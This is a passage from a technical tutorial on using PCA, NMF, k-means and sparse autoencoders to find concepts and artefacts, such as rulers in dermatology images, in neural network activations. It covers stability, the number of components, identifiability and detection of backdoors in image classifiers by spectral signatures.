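Here [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The numerator contains the terms that increase the coefficient, and the denominator those that decrease it. When the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the coefficient stops changing.

Finally, the algorithm makes the dictionary sparse by keeping the 1 per cent of weights with the largest absolute values in each direction and setting the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose MLP blocks have 14,336 neurons each, that leaves about 143 neurons per component. For the much smaller GPT-2, Shafran and colleagues keep 5 per cent. They also rescale each component's column of coefficients to length 1 and scale its direction inversely, so that the product stays the same.

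Something like this sparsity step is needed because the non-negative dictionary made the answer unique in the example. Once negative weights are allowed, (2, 0.5, −1) and (0, 1, 2) also reconstruct the four images exactly, with non-negative coefficients. But image 1 then has a ruler coefficient of 0.5, although it shows no ruler.

The starting values mostly affect speed. Across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the algorithm on average needed about 1,500 rounds when it started from a k-means solution, 2,500 from an SVD and 3,300 from random numbers, with large variation in each case. The quality of the components was similar for all three.

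### What each factor is for

Each column of V is a direction in the layer's activation space. It is not tied to a particular photograph, so the analyst can reuse it on new ones. Zhang and colleagues, for example, keep the dictionary fixed after fitting it and compute only new coefficients for new images. The directions still depend on the sample used to fit them.

The analyst can also use the dictionary to change what the network does. Image 3 contains one unit of ruler. Subtracting 1 × (0, 1, 2) from its activations (2, 2, 2) leaves (2, 1, 0), the activations of a lesion with no ruler. Adding the same vector to image 1's activations inserts a ruler into them without changing the photograph. The analyst can then run the remaining layers on the edited activations and see whether the diagnosis changes. With real data the reconstruction is imperfect, so it is safer to subtract the component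 from the original activations than to replace them with an edited reconstruction, which would also discard whatever the factorisation missed.

The coefficients belong to the inputs, so they provide the top-activating examples and heat maps that a person studies to label a component. Zhang and colleagues choose the examples by averaging the coefficients over each image. They then rescale each heat map to run from 0 to 1 and highlight only the areas above 0.5. This makes the relevant region easy to see but hides the component's strength, because an image where the component is weak can be highlighted as vividly as the best example.

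For text, the coefficients can be traced to particular tokens and their contexts. Shafran and colleagues regard this as a fundamental advantage over sparse autoencoders, because the table of coefficients shows which tokens helped create a component.

Researchers can also make images from the dictionary. In CRAFT, Fel and colleagues show the image crops with the largest coefficients next to synthetic images optimised until their activations align with the component's direction. The crops show what expresses the component in the data, but they may share an irrelevant property. The synthetic images give a second view that does not depend on which photographs are in the sample.

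Coefficients from different components cannot be compared directly, because the scale of each component is arbitrary. A ruler coefficient of 10 and a texture coefficient of 2 do not mean that an image is mostly ruler. Rescaling all the directions to the same length, and multiplying the coefficients to compensate, makes the coefficients show how much each component contributes to the activations. They still do not measure how much each component matters to the diagnosis.

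### Encoding a new input

Suppose that a new photograph arrives after the factorisation, with activations a. Finding its coefficients in the existing dictionary is called encoding it. For PCA this takes one line:

u = Vᵀ(a − μ)

The analyst subtracts the old average, not a new one, and computes the result's score along each direction. Because the directions are at right angles, the analyst can compute each score separately.

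NMF directions generally overlap, so the analyst has to find the coefficients together. With V fixed, the analyst looks for the non-negative u that minimises ‖a − Vu‖². This is the same non-negative least squares problem as in the alternating algorithm, but for a single row. A photograph with activations (4, 3, 2) gets a coefficient of 2 for texture and 1 for ruler.

The non-negativity constraint matters when the dictionary does not fit the activations perfectly. For activations of (4, 1, 0), ordinary least squares gives 1.83 units of texture and −0.17 units of ruler, and a negative amount of ruler is hard to interpret. Non-negative least squares gives 1.8 and 0, which reconstructs the activations as (3.6, 1.8, 0). The remaining error is a sign that the photograph contains something the dictionary lacks.

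Encoding also lets CRAFT apply the dictionary it learns from crops to entire photographs. To locate a component within a photograph, Fel and colleagues calculate how its coefficient would respond to a small change in each pixel. This is difficult because the coefficient comes from an optimisation, not a formula. They use implicit differentiation, which works out how the optimal answer shifts with the activations by using the conditions that any optimal answer must satisfy. This avoids retracing all the solver's steps. It also accounts for the constraint, so a coefficient held firmly at zero does not respond to a tiny change in the image, whereas simply inverting the dictionary would make it respond.

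A common shortcut is to skip the optimisation and measure the cosine between the new activations and each direction. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) does this with an NMF dictionary. The shortcut is fast, but overlapping directions raise one another's scores. Image 1, for example, has a cosine of 0.2 with the ruler direction, although non-negative least squares gives it a coefficient of 0. The paper's method also trains a threshold for each concept to remove low similarities, which should help with this problem.

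### Writing a concept and reading it

The contaminated scores are an instance of a more general point. The direction along which a concept changes the activations need not be the best direction for detecting the concept. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, call the first the encoding direction, because the network uses it to write the concept into its activations. The second is the decoding direction, or filter, which reads it out again. ("Encoding" here refers to what the network does, not to the analyst's calculation of coefficients.)

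They start from a simple model in which activations are a sum of a signal and a distractor:

a = αs + βd

In the equation a = αs + βd, a is the activation, s is the concept's encoding direction, and α is the amount of the concept in the input. The vector d stands for noise or other concepts, present in an amount β. A filter w produces the score wᵀa = α(wᵀs) + β(wᵀd). If w is at right angles to d and wᵀs = 1, the score is exactly α. These conditions don't require w to point in the same direction as s.

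In the example, a ruler raises neurons 2 and 3, so its encoding direction is (0, 1, 2). But lesion texture also raises neuron 2, so that neuron is an unreliable sign of a ruler. The filter (0, 0, 0.5) gives neuron 2 no weight and produces scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1 for the four images. Using the encoding direction as the filter instead, scaled so that one unit of ruler scores 1, gives 0.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1. These scores still separate the images with a ruler from those without, but a texture six times as strong as in image 1 would score 1.2 with no ruler present, more than the ruler in image 4.

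The filter would be equally unsuitable for editing. Reducing its score for image 3 to zero by changing only neuron 3 would mean turning (2, 2, 2) into (2, 2, 0). Neuron 2 would still have the extra activation that the ruler caused, and no combination of texture and ruler produces (2, 2, 0).

This also explains the odd PCA results. The second component was close to the ruler's encoding direction but detected rulers badly, while the first, with its sign reversed, separated the images correctly despite a cosine of only 0.37 with that direction. PCA's directions are at right angles, so under its assumptions each direction serves as its own filter. Because the ruler and texture directions are not at right angles, no single direction can both match the ruler's and ignore the texture.

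For an NMF dictionary, the encoding directions are the columns of V. When the non-negativity constraint doesn't affect an input's coefficients, they can be calculated by applying filters, which are the columns of V(VᵀV)⁻¹. For the ruler, that filter is about (−0.08, 0.17, 0.42). It gives the same result as (0, 0, 0.5) on every mixture of texture and ruler, but its weights are quite different. The negative weight on neuron 1, which rulers never affect, cancels the texture's contribution to neuron 2.

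Someone who read the filter as a description of the concept would conclude that rulers suppress neuron 1. Neuroscientists had the same problem when they trained linear models to decode brain activity. Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn that such a model can have large weights on sensors whose signal is statistically independent of the process under study. They propose a way to convert the filter into the pattern that the process produces.

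Concept activation vectors (CAVs) have the same problem, because the weights of the classifier behind them form a filter. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the consequences with artefacts they created themselves. For example, they added a timestamp to 1 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019. They could then measure the true encoding direction by comparing an image's activations with and without the timestamp. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network they examined, and in two other datasets with controlled concepts, CAVs from a classifier separated the examples better. Pattern-CAVs, which estimate the encoding direction, had higher cosine similarity to the true direction. These results are compatible because the classifier is trained to separate examples, not to recover the encoding direction.

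The formula behind the Pattern-CAV converts any score z into an encoding direction:

s = cov(a, z) / var(z)

For each neuron, this gives the average change in activation that accompanies a one-unit increase in the score. If z records only whether a concept is present, the formula reduces to the average activations with the concept minus the average without it.

Subtracting the averages can give the wrong direction for a concept when the two groups of images also differ in other ways, which matters for medical images. In the example, the average with a ruler is (1, 1.5, 2) and the average without one is (3, 1.5, 0). The difference, (−2, 0, 2), is a ruler minus a unit of lesion texture, because the images with rulers happen to contain less texture. Its cosine with the ruler direction is only 0.63. In dermatology the bias would probably go the other way, since rulers tend to accompany worrying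 lesions. The estimated ruler direction would then include some features of suspicious lesions, and suppressing it would remove part of the evidence for melanoma.

Doumanoglou and colleagues recognise that concepts are often correlated in this way, and recommend applying the formula only to inputs that contain the concept, using differences in its strength. In their test on artificial data, where they knew the true directions, this made the estimated directions align with them perfectly. It should also help with rulers, provided that the strength of the ruler signal among ruler images is unrelated to the lesion. The score must vary among the selected inputs, so recording only whether the concept is present is no longer enough.

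Someone auditing a network should use the coefficients, or a filter, to find images that contain the artefact, and use the encoding direction to remove the artefact or test its effect.

### Different names for the same matrices

There is no standard notation, and the same letter can mean opposite things in different papers. Zhang and colleagues use V for the activations and U for the part the factorisation does not capture. The letter W is the dictionary in CRAFT but the coefficients in scikit-learn.

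| Where | Activations | Coefficients | Dictionary | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, general framework | A | U | V | A ≈ UVᵀ |
| Fel and colleagues, CRAFT | A | U | W | A ≈ UWᵀ |
| Schrodi and colleagues | A | U | C | A ≈ UCᵀ |
| Zhang and colleagues | V | S | P, transposed | V = SP + U |
| Shafran and colleagues | A, transposed | Y, transposed | Z | A ≈ ZY |
| scikit-learn's NMF | X | W | H, transposed | X ≈ WH |

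Shafran and colleagues transpose the activation matrix, so their dictionary comes first in the product. They describe the coefficients' random starting values inconsistently. In the main text they draw them from a normal distribution, which would make about half of them negative, but in the appendix they draw them uniformly between 0 and 1, which keeps them non-negative as the method requires.

The reliable way to tell the two factors apart is by their dimensions. Both have the number of components as one dimension. The other is the number of neurons for the dictionary, and the number of inputs, patches or tokens for the coefficients.

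## Choosing a method and the number of components

A factorisation returns as many components as the analyst asks for, whether or not the layer contains that many concepts. Different methods return different components from the same matrix, often with similar accuracy. The analyst therefore has to decide which components to trust before anyone names them, and four measurements help.

### What to measure

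Reconstruction error is the quantity that all the methods minimise. Dividing it by the size of the activation matrix makes it comparable between layers:

relative error = ‖A − UVᵀ‖ / ‖A‖

An error of 0 means the components reconstruct the activations perfectly, and an error of 1 means they do no better than a table of zeros. The error measures how much of the activations the components miss, but not whether the missing part matters.

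Sparsity is the share of zeros among the coefficients. With 25 components and a sparsity of 0.8, an input uses five components on average, which is few enough for a person to take in.

Stability measures how similar the directions are across runs that use different subsets of the data or different random starting points. If it is low, another analyst studying the same network might label a different set of concepts.

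Faithfulness measures how well the components capture the information that the rest of the network uses. To test it, the analyst passes the reconstructed activations through the remaining layers and checks whether the predictions stay the same, or removes the most important components one by one and records how fast accuracy falls. A good score on this or any of the other three measurements does not mean that a person can name the components.

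### PCA, NMF and k-means

Fel and colleagues compared these three methods on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the penultimate layer of three networks. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Measure | PCA | NMF | k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Share of zero coefficients | 0 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Instability across subsets | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
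| Shift in the overall distribution of activations | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from the nearest real activation | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Lower is better in every row except the second. The paper describes sparsity as the proportion of non-zero coefficients, but the figures only make sense as the proportion of zeros. For k-means, 0.95 implies about 20 components. The methods ranked the same on error, sparsity and stability in the other two networks.

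PCA has the lowest error, as theory requires, but NMF's is only slightly higher. On the usual definition of relative error, PCA leaves 29 per cent (0.54²) of the squared size of the activations unexplained, and NMF leaves 32 per cent. NMF, however, sets almost half the coefficients to zero and gives much more consistent directions. Studies with people, including one by Zhang and colleagues, also support using NMF.

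PCA was unstable here because the photographs changed, and the SVD gives the same answer every time only for the same matrix. If two components explain 3.1 and 3.0 per cent of the variance, any rotation of the pair explains almost as much, so a slightly different sample can produce quite different directions.

But this comparison probably makes k-means and NMF look more consistent between runs than they are. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, and images of one class share much of their activation, so any two cluster centres point in roughly similar directions. Even wrongly matched centres from two runs therefore have a fairly high cosine, whereas two unrelated PCA directions have a cosine near 0. A fairer test compares the cosine between matched components from different runs with the typical cosine between different components of a single run.

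### When a good reconstruction changes the prediction

A small reconstruction error can change the network's output slightly or greatly, depending on which neurons it affects. Suppose a network computes its melanoma score as 0.1 times the first neuron's activation plus 10 times the third's, and an image has activations (2, 2, 2). The reconstructions (1.5, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1.5) have the same error, but the first lowers the score from 20.2 to 20.15, while the second lowers it to 15.2.

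In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly and replaced their activations with reconstructions from CRAFT. The network then recognised only 40 per cent of the images of trains.

Their remedy is to add a second term to the objective of NMF:

½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the network's predicted probabilities from the real activations, and q is its predicted probabilities from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q departs from p and is 0 when they are identical. The constant λ sets the weight of the KL term. Because the objective now includes part of the network, multiplicative updates no longer work, so FACE adjusts each factor in small steps that lower the objective and resets any negative entries to zero.

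With 25 components per class, Bhusal and colleagues obtained these averages for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes. ICE is the NMF method of Zhang and colleagues, and a higher deletion score means that accuracy falls faster when the experimenters remove the most important components:

| Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
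| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |

The method with the lowest error changed the predictions most. FACE's advantage over CRAFT in KL divergence is modest here, though it was larger on the other network and datasets. Predictions can also change substantially even when the average divergence is low. Pinsker's inequality limits how much two distributions can differ for a given divergence, and an average of 0.22 still allows up to a third of the probability to move between classes.

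FACE also scores well partly because it optimises for the agreement that the tests measure. Bhusal and colleagues did not test whether people find its components easier or harder to name. For the class "gray hair", CRAFT's top component showed hair, while FACE's showed facial features. FACE's component may describe the network accurately, but it is harder to label.

In an audit, the useful components are those that affect the diagnosis, so FACE is a sensible choice for finding what drives a particular class. It is less suitable for finding out what a layer contains, because a ruler that the network represents but does not use adds nothing to the KL term. The weight λ also needs tuning. Values above about 1,000 made the components less faithful on the ImageNet and COCO photograph collections, while a network with four classes benefited from values up to about 100,000. An analyst who prefers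 ordinary NMF can still check the reconstruction by running it through the rest of the network and counting the changed predictions.

### Sparse autoencoders and stability

SAEs reconstruct activations better than the older methods at the same sparsity, but their dictionaries can change substantially from one training run to the next. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 2,000 directions on the vision transformer DINOv2, changing only the random seed between runs. They measured stability as the average cosine between matched directions. A standard SAE explained 89.5 per cent of the variance with a stability of 0.54, while semi-NMF explained 67.4 per cent with a stability of 0.93.

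Their alternative, the archetypal SAE, restricts where a direction can point. Each direction must be a weighted average of real activations:

direction = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₘcₘ

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the vectors c₁ to cₘ are 32,000 cluster centres that k-means finds in the data. A relaxed version allows a small deviation from this weighted average. It explained 89.3 per cent of the variance with a stability of 0.93, which removes most of the trade-off between accuracy and consistency. But some of that stability may come from duplication, because near-copies are easy to match. The two most similar directions had a cosine of 0.97 in the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 0.999 in the semi-NMF dictionary.

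*Archetypal SAE* tests methods on collages whose contents are known. Each collage shows four objects, drawn from a set of 9 to 20 kinds, and each method was given as many components as there were kinds. For each kind of object, the test used the component and threshold that best predicted its presence. On DINOv2, accuracy was 80 per cent for PCA, 81 per cent for a standard SAE, 83 per cent for semi-NMF and about 95 per cent for the archetypal SAEs.

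These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a detector that always outputs "absent" is right 56 per cent of the time with 9 kinds and 80 per cent with 20, if all kinds are equally common. Most methods therefore separated the objects only partially, even with the correct number of components.

### Comparisons with labelled directions

When labelled examples of a concept exist, a direction fitted to them usually detects it better than an unsupervised component. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this for 500 concepts in two language models. It measured AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept scored 0.942. An SAE feature chosen by its existing label scored 0.695, and PCA scored 0.652.

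This test severely handicapped PCA by using only its first component. That component was usually computed from texts that all contained the concept, and the largest variation among such texts may have nothing to do with the concept. An analyst who looks through 25 components might find a better one. SAEs improved greatly, to 0.917, when Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the feature, so much of the gap came from failing to find the right feature rather than from the dictionary lacking it. PCA also did substantially worse when only about 1 per cent of the texts contained the concept, which is more worrying for anyone looking for rulers.

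SAEs also did poorly in the benchmark's test of steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its output expresses a concept. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this finding. They matched SAE features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts and found that the chosen features steered almost as well as LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model, though less well than a written instruction. Their procedure keeps only the 50 best matches that also seem likely to affect the output, so the result is weak evidence about the average feature.

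*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) presents a mechanistic interpretability benchmark that gives PCA more help, by using labelled data to select components. One task concerns what a language model knows about cities. The experimenters copy the values of the selected components from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another, and check whether the model's answer about one attribute, such as the continent, changes while its answers about other attributes do not. For the continent in Gemma-2, average accuracy was 63 per cent with PCA components, 64 with SAE features and 66 with plain neurons. Directions fitted to the task with supervision reached 75 per cent, so directions can do better than neurons, but PCA did not find the right ones.

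On a multiple-choice task with about 100 examples, PCA fell much further behind, scoring 57 per cent against 84 per cent for neurons in Gemma-2. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the shortage of data was the cause. PCA cannot return more directions than the matrix has rows, so with a small sample it cannot cover most of a large activation space.

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an unsupervised method that divides activation space into regions and finds a few directions of variation within each, combining clustering with something close to PCA. On the continent task in Gemma-2, it scored 85.7 per cent at its best layer, compared with 70.0 for PCA and 84.2 for the supervised method. On the multiple-choice task in Llama-3.1, however, PCA scored higher, with 74.3 per cent against 70.5.

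*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) compares SAEs with PCA, NMF and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for components that vary independently of one another. The data are embeddings in which a satellite-image model describes each ten-metre square of land with a list of 64 or 128 numbers. With 16 active features per square, trained SAEs explained about 97 per cent of the variance in the 64-number embeddings, while 16 principal components explained 70 per cent. All the SAEs also did better than ICA and NMF.

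PCA used the same 16 directions for every square, while an SAE could choose a different 16 from 1,024 for each one, so the dictionaries differed in size even though the number of active features matched. Even an SAE with random, untrained directions explained 78 per cent. Someone who plans to label every component would have 16 to study with PCA and 1,024 with the SAE.

The results for random directions also show that interpretability scores can be misleading. The typical PCA component was associated with 9 of 20 groups of land features, such as water or cropland, whereas 88 per cent of the features of one trained SAE, and 89 per cent of those in the random dictionary, were associated with at most one group. A feature active on 1 or 2 per cent of the land can hardly match many groups, whatever its direction, and most of the SAE's features matched none. The selected SAE features were also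 worse at detecting their groups than the best raw dimensions of the embedding, with an average AUROC of 0.75 against 0.84.

### Setting the number of components

A common starting point is to plot the reconstruction error for a range of values of k and look for the point where the curve flattens. SVD without centring gives the lowest possible error for every k in a single calculation, so it shows how much any linear method could gain from more components. The error of the best solution never rises with k, so minimising it cannot identify the best k, and on real data the curve often bends too gradually to show a clear point where it flattens.

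Faithfulness can also be plotted against the number of components, k. Bhusal and colleagues varied k from 5 to 50 for FACE, and their faithfulness scores on ImageNet and COCO rose steeply up to 25 components and then levelled off. That supports 25 as a starting value for one class, but they did not examine whether rare concepts need more. For SAEs, the reconstruction error is little help in choosing the dictionary size. Benson and colleagues found that going from 512 to 2,048 features, with 16 active, changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point.

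The four-image example from the previous section shows what happens when k is too small. It contains two concepts, lesion texture (2, 1, 0) and a ruler (0, 1, 2). With k = 1, NMF returns a direction of about (0.81, 0.53, 0.24), which is mostly texture with some ruler. This direction accounts for 82 per cent of the squared size of the matrix, yet the image of a ruler on plain skin has the lowest coefficient of the four. On real data, too small a k produces components whose top-activating examples fall into two or three unrelated groups.

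Using k = 3 doesn't improve the reconstruction, which is already perfect with k = 2. But NMF may now return the components (2, 1, 0), (0, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 2). The third component fits image 3, the lesion beside a ruler, by itself. Image 3 then has a ruler coefficient of 0, so anyone who used the ruler component to find rulers would miss it.

Other signs that k is too large are near-identical directions, components that appear in only one or two photographs, and a single theme spread over several components. Shafran and colleagues found this spreading in models with 8,000 regions, where 61 per cent of the regions they examined had at least one close neighbour with the same theme. For instance, separate regions for happiness and surprise belonged to a wider neighbourhood of emotions. Splitting may be useful when it distinguishes, say, "ruler with black ticks" from "ruler with a blue edge".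 However, the analyst should check for other ruler components before removing one.

Repeated runs help to separate recurring components from accidental ones:

1. For each candidate k, run the factorisation from about five random starting points, and again on several random halves of the images.
2. Scale all directions to length 1 and calculate the cosine between every component of one run and every component of another.
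3. Pair the components so that the total of the cosines is as large as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this.
4. Read the cosines one by one, starting with the lowest.

Pairing the most similar components first can make a component that recurs across runs look as if it doesn't. Suppose that component P has cosines of 0.95 and 0.90 with components R and S of another run, and that Q has cosines of 0.92 and 0.30 with them. Pairing P with R first leaves Q with S, at 0.30. Pairing P with S and Q with R gives 0.90 and 0.92, which shows that both components recur.

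The individual values matter because an average can hide the component the analyst is looking for. If 24 components match at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the average is still 0.92. A weakly matched component is worth examining more closely rather than discarding, because half of a small sample may contain only two or three rulers.

For PCA, changing the random seed does not test stability, so the analyst has to vary the images instead, and should ignore the sign of the cosine when comparing components. For scikit-learn's NMF, the analyst has to request random starting values, because runs with the default settings can agree simply because they start from the same values. High stability alone is not a reason to choose a particular k, since a single component that points towards the average activation will be very stable but almost useless.

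The last constraint is the time available for labelling. If a person needs three minutes per component, 25 components take an hour and a quarter, and 1,024 take 51 hours. Methods such as CRAFT and FACE produce a separate dictionary for each class, so the number of components to label is multiplied by the number of classes. A practical compromise is to label a dictionary of moderate size first, then fit one about twice as large and inspect only the components that have no good match among those already labelled.

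### Which method for which purpose

| Purpose | Method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Take a first look at a layer, or check for massive activations | PCA | Study both ends of each component, and don't expect one concept per component |
| Find components that a person can name in an image network with ReLU | NMF, starting with about 25 components per class | Repeat with random starting points and on subsets of the images |
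| Do the same where activations can be negative | Semi-NMF | Look for near-duplicate directions |
| Sort images into groups, one group each | k-means | An image with both a lesion and a ruler can only be in one group |
| Find what affects the predictions for one class | FACE | Tune λ, and allow for components that are hard to name |
| Make a detailed inventory with thousands of entries | Sparse autoencoder, preferably archetypal | Compare it with a random dictionary, and plan how to label it |
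| Detect an artefact for which labelled examples exist | Difference of averages, or a concept activation vector | It cannot reveal artefacts that nobody suspected |

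## When an artefact gets a component of its own and when it does not

PCA, NMF and most of their relatives are fitted only to reduce the reconstruction error, so a ruler gets its own component only if this lowers the error more than using the component for something else would. For PCA, one can calculate when that happens.

### How much variance an artefact adds

Suppose that an artefact is present in a share p of the rows (p now means prevalence, not the number of neurons) and shifts the activations of those rows by a vector δ. Let t be 1 for a row with the artefact and 0 for a row without it. The average of t is p. In a share p of the rows, t is 1 − p above this average, and in the rest it is p below it, so its variance is

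p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Each unit of t moves the activations by a distance ‖δ‖, and variance grows with the square of distance. If the artefact is unrelated to everything else in the images, it therefore adds

p(1 − p)‖δ‖²

to the variance that already exists along its direction.

In an example layer, the background variance is 1 in every direction except one. In that direction, which is at right angles to δ, differences in lesion size produce a variance of 4. The artefact's shift has length 5.

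| Rows with the artefact | Variance it adds | Total variance along δ | Place among the components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.49 | 1.49 | Behind lesion size |
| 20% | 4 | 5 | First |
| 50% | 6.25 | 7.25 | First |
| 98% | 0.49 | 1.49 | Behind lesion size |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | Lost in the background |

Centring removes an artefact that is equally strong in every row, but an artefact whose strength varies between rows, such as dark corners of different sizes, still adds variance.

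At 2 per cent the artefact is still the second component, but only because it has no competitor other than lesion size. A real layer may have dozens of directions with more variance than 1.49. Small samples also make the artefact harder to detect. If the activations of 2,048 neurons were pure noise with a variance of 1, the first component calculated from 500 rows would appear to have a variance of about 9. A standard result of random matrix theory implies that a direction with a true variance of 1.49 begins to stand out from such noise only at about 8,500 rows.

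A much stronger effect on the activations can compensate for rarity. At a prevalence of 1 per cent, roughly the share of images with annotated rulers in ISIC 2019, the shift would need a length of about 17 to match lesion size. Raising the prevalence is usually easier, for example by using only images that the network classifies as melanoma, if rulers are more common among those images.

An analyst who already suspects rulers can do this calculation before labelling anything. They can estimate δ by pasting a ruler into some photographs and recording how the activations change. If p(1 − p)‖δ‖² is far below the variance of the last component they intend to keep, PCA is unlikely to give rulers a component of their own.

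### Spectral signatures

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) uses the same variance formula in a proof. In a backdoor attack, someone adds mislabelled images with a small mark to the training data, such as cars with a brown pixel labelled as cats. The network learns to classify anything with the mark as a cat. The mark is in effect a deliberate artefact.

Tran, Li and Mądry show that the first principal component separates the marked images from the rest if

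‖δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/p

for a prevalence p below one half. Here δ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. "Separates" means that some cutoff on the size of the score, ignoring its sign, misplaces less than a share p of each group.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an analyst can conclude little when it fails. In the example above, σ² is 4, so at a prevalence of 20 per cent the condition requires a squared shift of at least 120. The squared shift is only 25, yet the artefact is still the first component.

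Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. When they added marked cars to the cat class, its largest singular value rose from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second rose only from 892 to 1,031. They then removed the images with the most extreme scores on the first component, which eliminated all or nearly all of the marked images in most runs but left 57 of 250 in one run. Detection still worked when they combined cats and dogs into one class, which increases the variance among the clean images.

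The method failed on raw pixels. Tran and colleagues suggest that training amplifies the mark inside the network because the mark predicts the label so well. If so, an artefact that the network relies on heavily is more likely to get a component than one it mostly ignores, which would help an audit. But rulers are a harder case than planted marks, because a ruler only makes melanoma more likely, whereas the mark determines the label. The marked images also show cars among cats, so part of the shift may come from the cars.

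### An artefact that never appears alone

A common and strong artefact can still be inseparable from whatever accompanies it. In the earlier four-image example, NMF recovered lesion texture, (2, 1, 0), and a ruler, (0, 1, 2). Without the fourth image, which showed a ruler on plain skin, two different dictionaries fit the data exactly:

| Image | Activations | Amounts of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) | Amounts of (2, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 2) |
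|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

In the last column, the second component represents "lesion with a ruler". Infinitely many solutions lie in between, such as (1, 1.5, 2), which is a ruler with half a unit of lesion texture. All of them reconstruct the three images perfectly without negative numbers, so the objective does not favour the pure ruler. Restoring the fourth image excludes every solution except the pure ruler.

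The second component has coefficients of 0, 0 and 1 in every solution, so it always identifies the image with the ruler, but its direction remains uncertain. Subtracting (2, 2, 2) from image 3 would remove the lesion along with the ruler, so we could not tell from any change in the diagnosis whether the ruler had affected it.

*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) explains that an exact NMF cannot be unique if every row that contains one component also contains another. The ruler is such a case, because the only image that contains it also contains lesion texture. The solution also cannot be unique if every neuron in one component belongs to another. With two components, avoiding both kinds of overlap guarantees a unique solution, but with more components it does not.

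Nearly every dermatology photograph shows a lesion, so with one row per photograph, a ruler may never appear without a lesion. Using one row per patch helps, because some patches show only a ruler and plain skin. It helps less in late layers, where the activations at one position depend on a large part of the picture. Patches of a single size are also poorly suited to features spread across the whole image. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reports this limitation for its NMF method on photographs of faces.

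### Conditions for a unique NMF

The best-known guarantee of uniqueness is separability, which requires every component to have at least one row that contains only that component. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) explains that remote-sensing researchers call this the pure-pixel assumption, because each material in a satellite image must have a pixel to itself. If every component also has a neuron that responds to it alone, the exact factorisation is unique apart from order and scale.

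Gillis and Rajkó note that most datasets do not satisfy separability for both factors. A weaker condition, that the rows and neurons are sufficiently scattered, also guarantees uniqueness. They must include mixtures close enough to the extremes, but none has to be pure. Checking this condition is NP-hard in general.

Donoho and Stodden's *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* gives conditions for recovering the correct parts from pictures made of movable parts. Each part in each position must have a pixel of its own, and the collection must contain every combination of positions. The paper also shows that a matrix whose values are all well above zero has many exact factorisations. This is a reason to avoid averaging each photograph's activations into a single row, since a neuron's average is zero only if its activation is zero everywhere in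 the picture.

Their test images, called Swimmer, are 256 stick figures with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF recovered all 16 limb positions. It did not isolate the torso, which is in every image, and left "ghosts" of it in several other components. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, had the same problem even with 17 components, enough for the limbs and the torso. The share of the torso in each component depended on the random starting values. An artefact present in every photograph could similarly be missing from the PCA components and leave traces throughout an NMF dictionary.

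These theorems assume an exact factorisation, but factorising real activations always leaves some error. The theorems are most useful for deciding which images to collect. If rulers appear only next to lesions, a few dozen photographs of rulers on healthy skin may help more than a better solver.

### Merged components

PCA can merge two common properties. In the variance example, the ruler and lesion size have equal variance when about 14 per cent of rows contain a ruler. PCA can then return any two perpendicular directions in the plane that contains both. Correlation between the properties can also merge them. If clinicians measure large lesions more often, and 20 per cent of rows contain a ruler, a correlation of only 0.22 gives the first component weights of 0.85 on the ruler and 0.53 on lesion size.

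*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a model that processes signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Some events consist mainly of clean light pulses, and others mainly of auxiliary pulses, which the detector does not fully digitise and which are more likely to be noise. The tenth principal component combined clean and auxiliary activity in one direction, while an SAE had separate features for them. This is partly because PCA can place opposites at the two ends of one component, and an SAE with non-negative coefficients cannot. The SAE's separation was also incomplete, since its main feature for clean events also responded to brightness, and clean events in this sample tend to be brighter.

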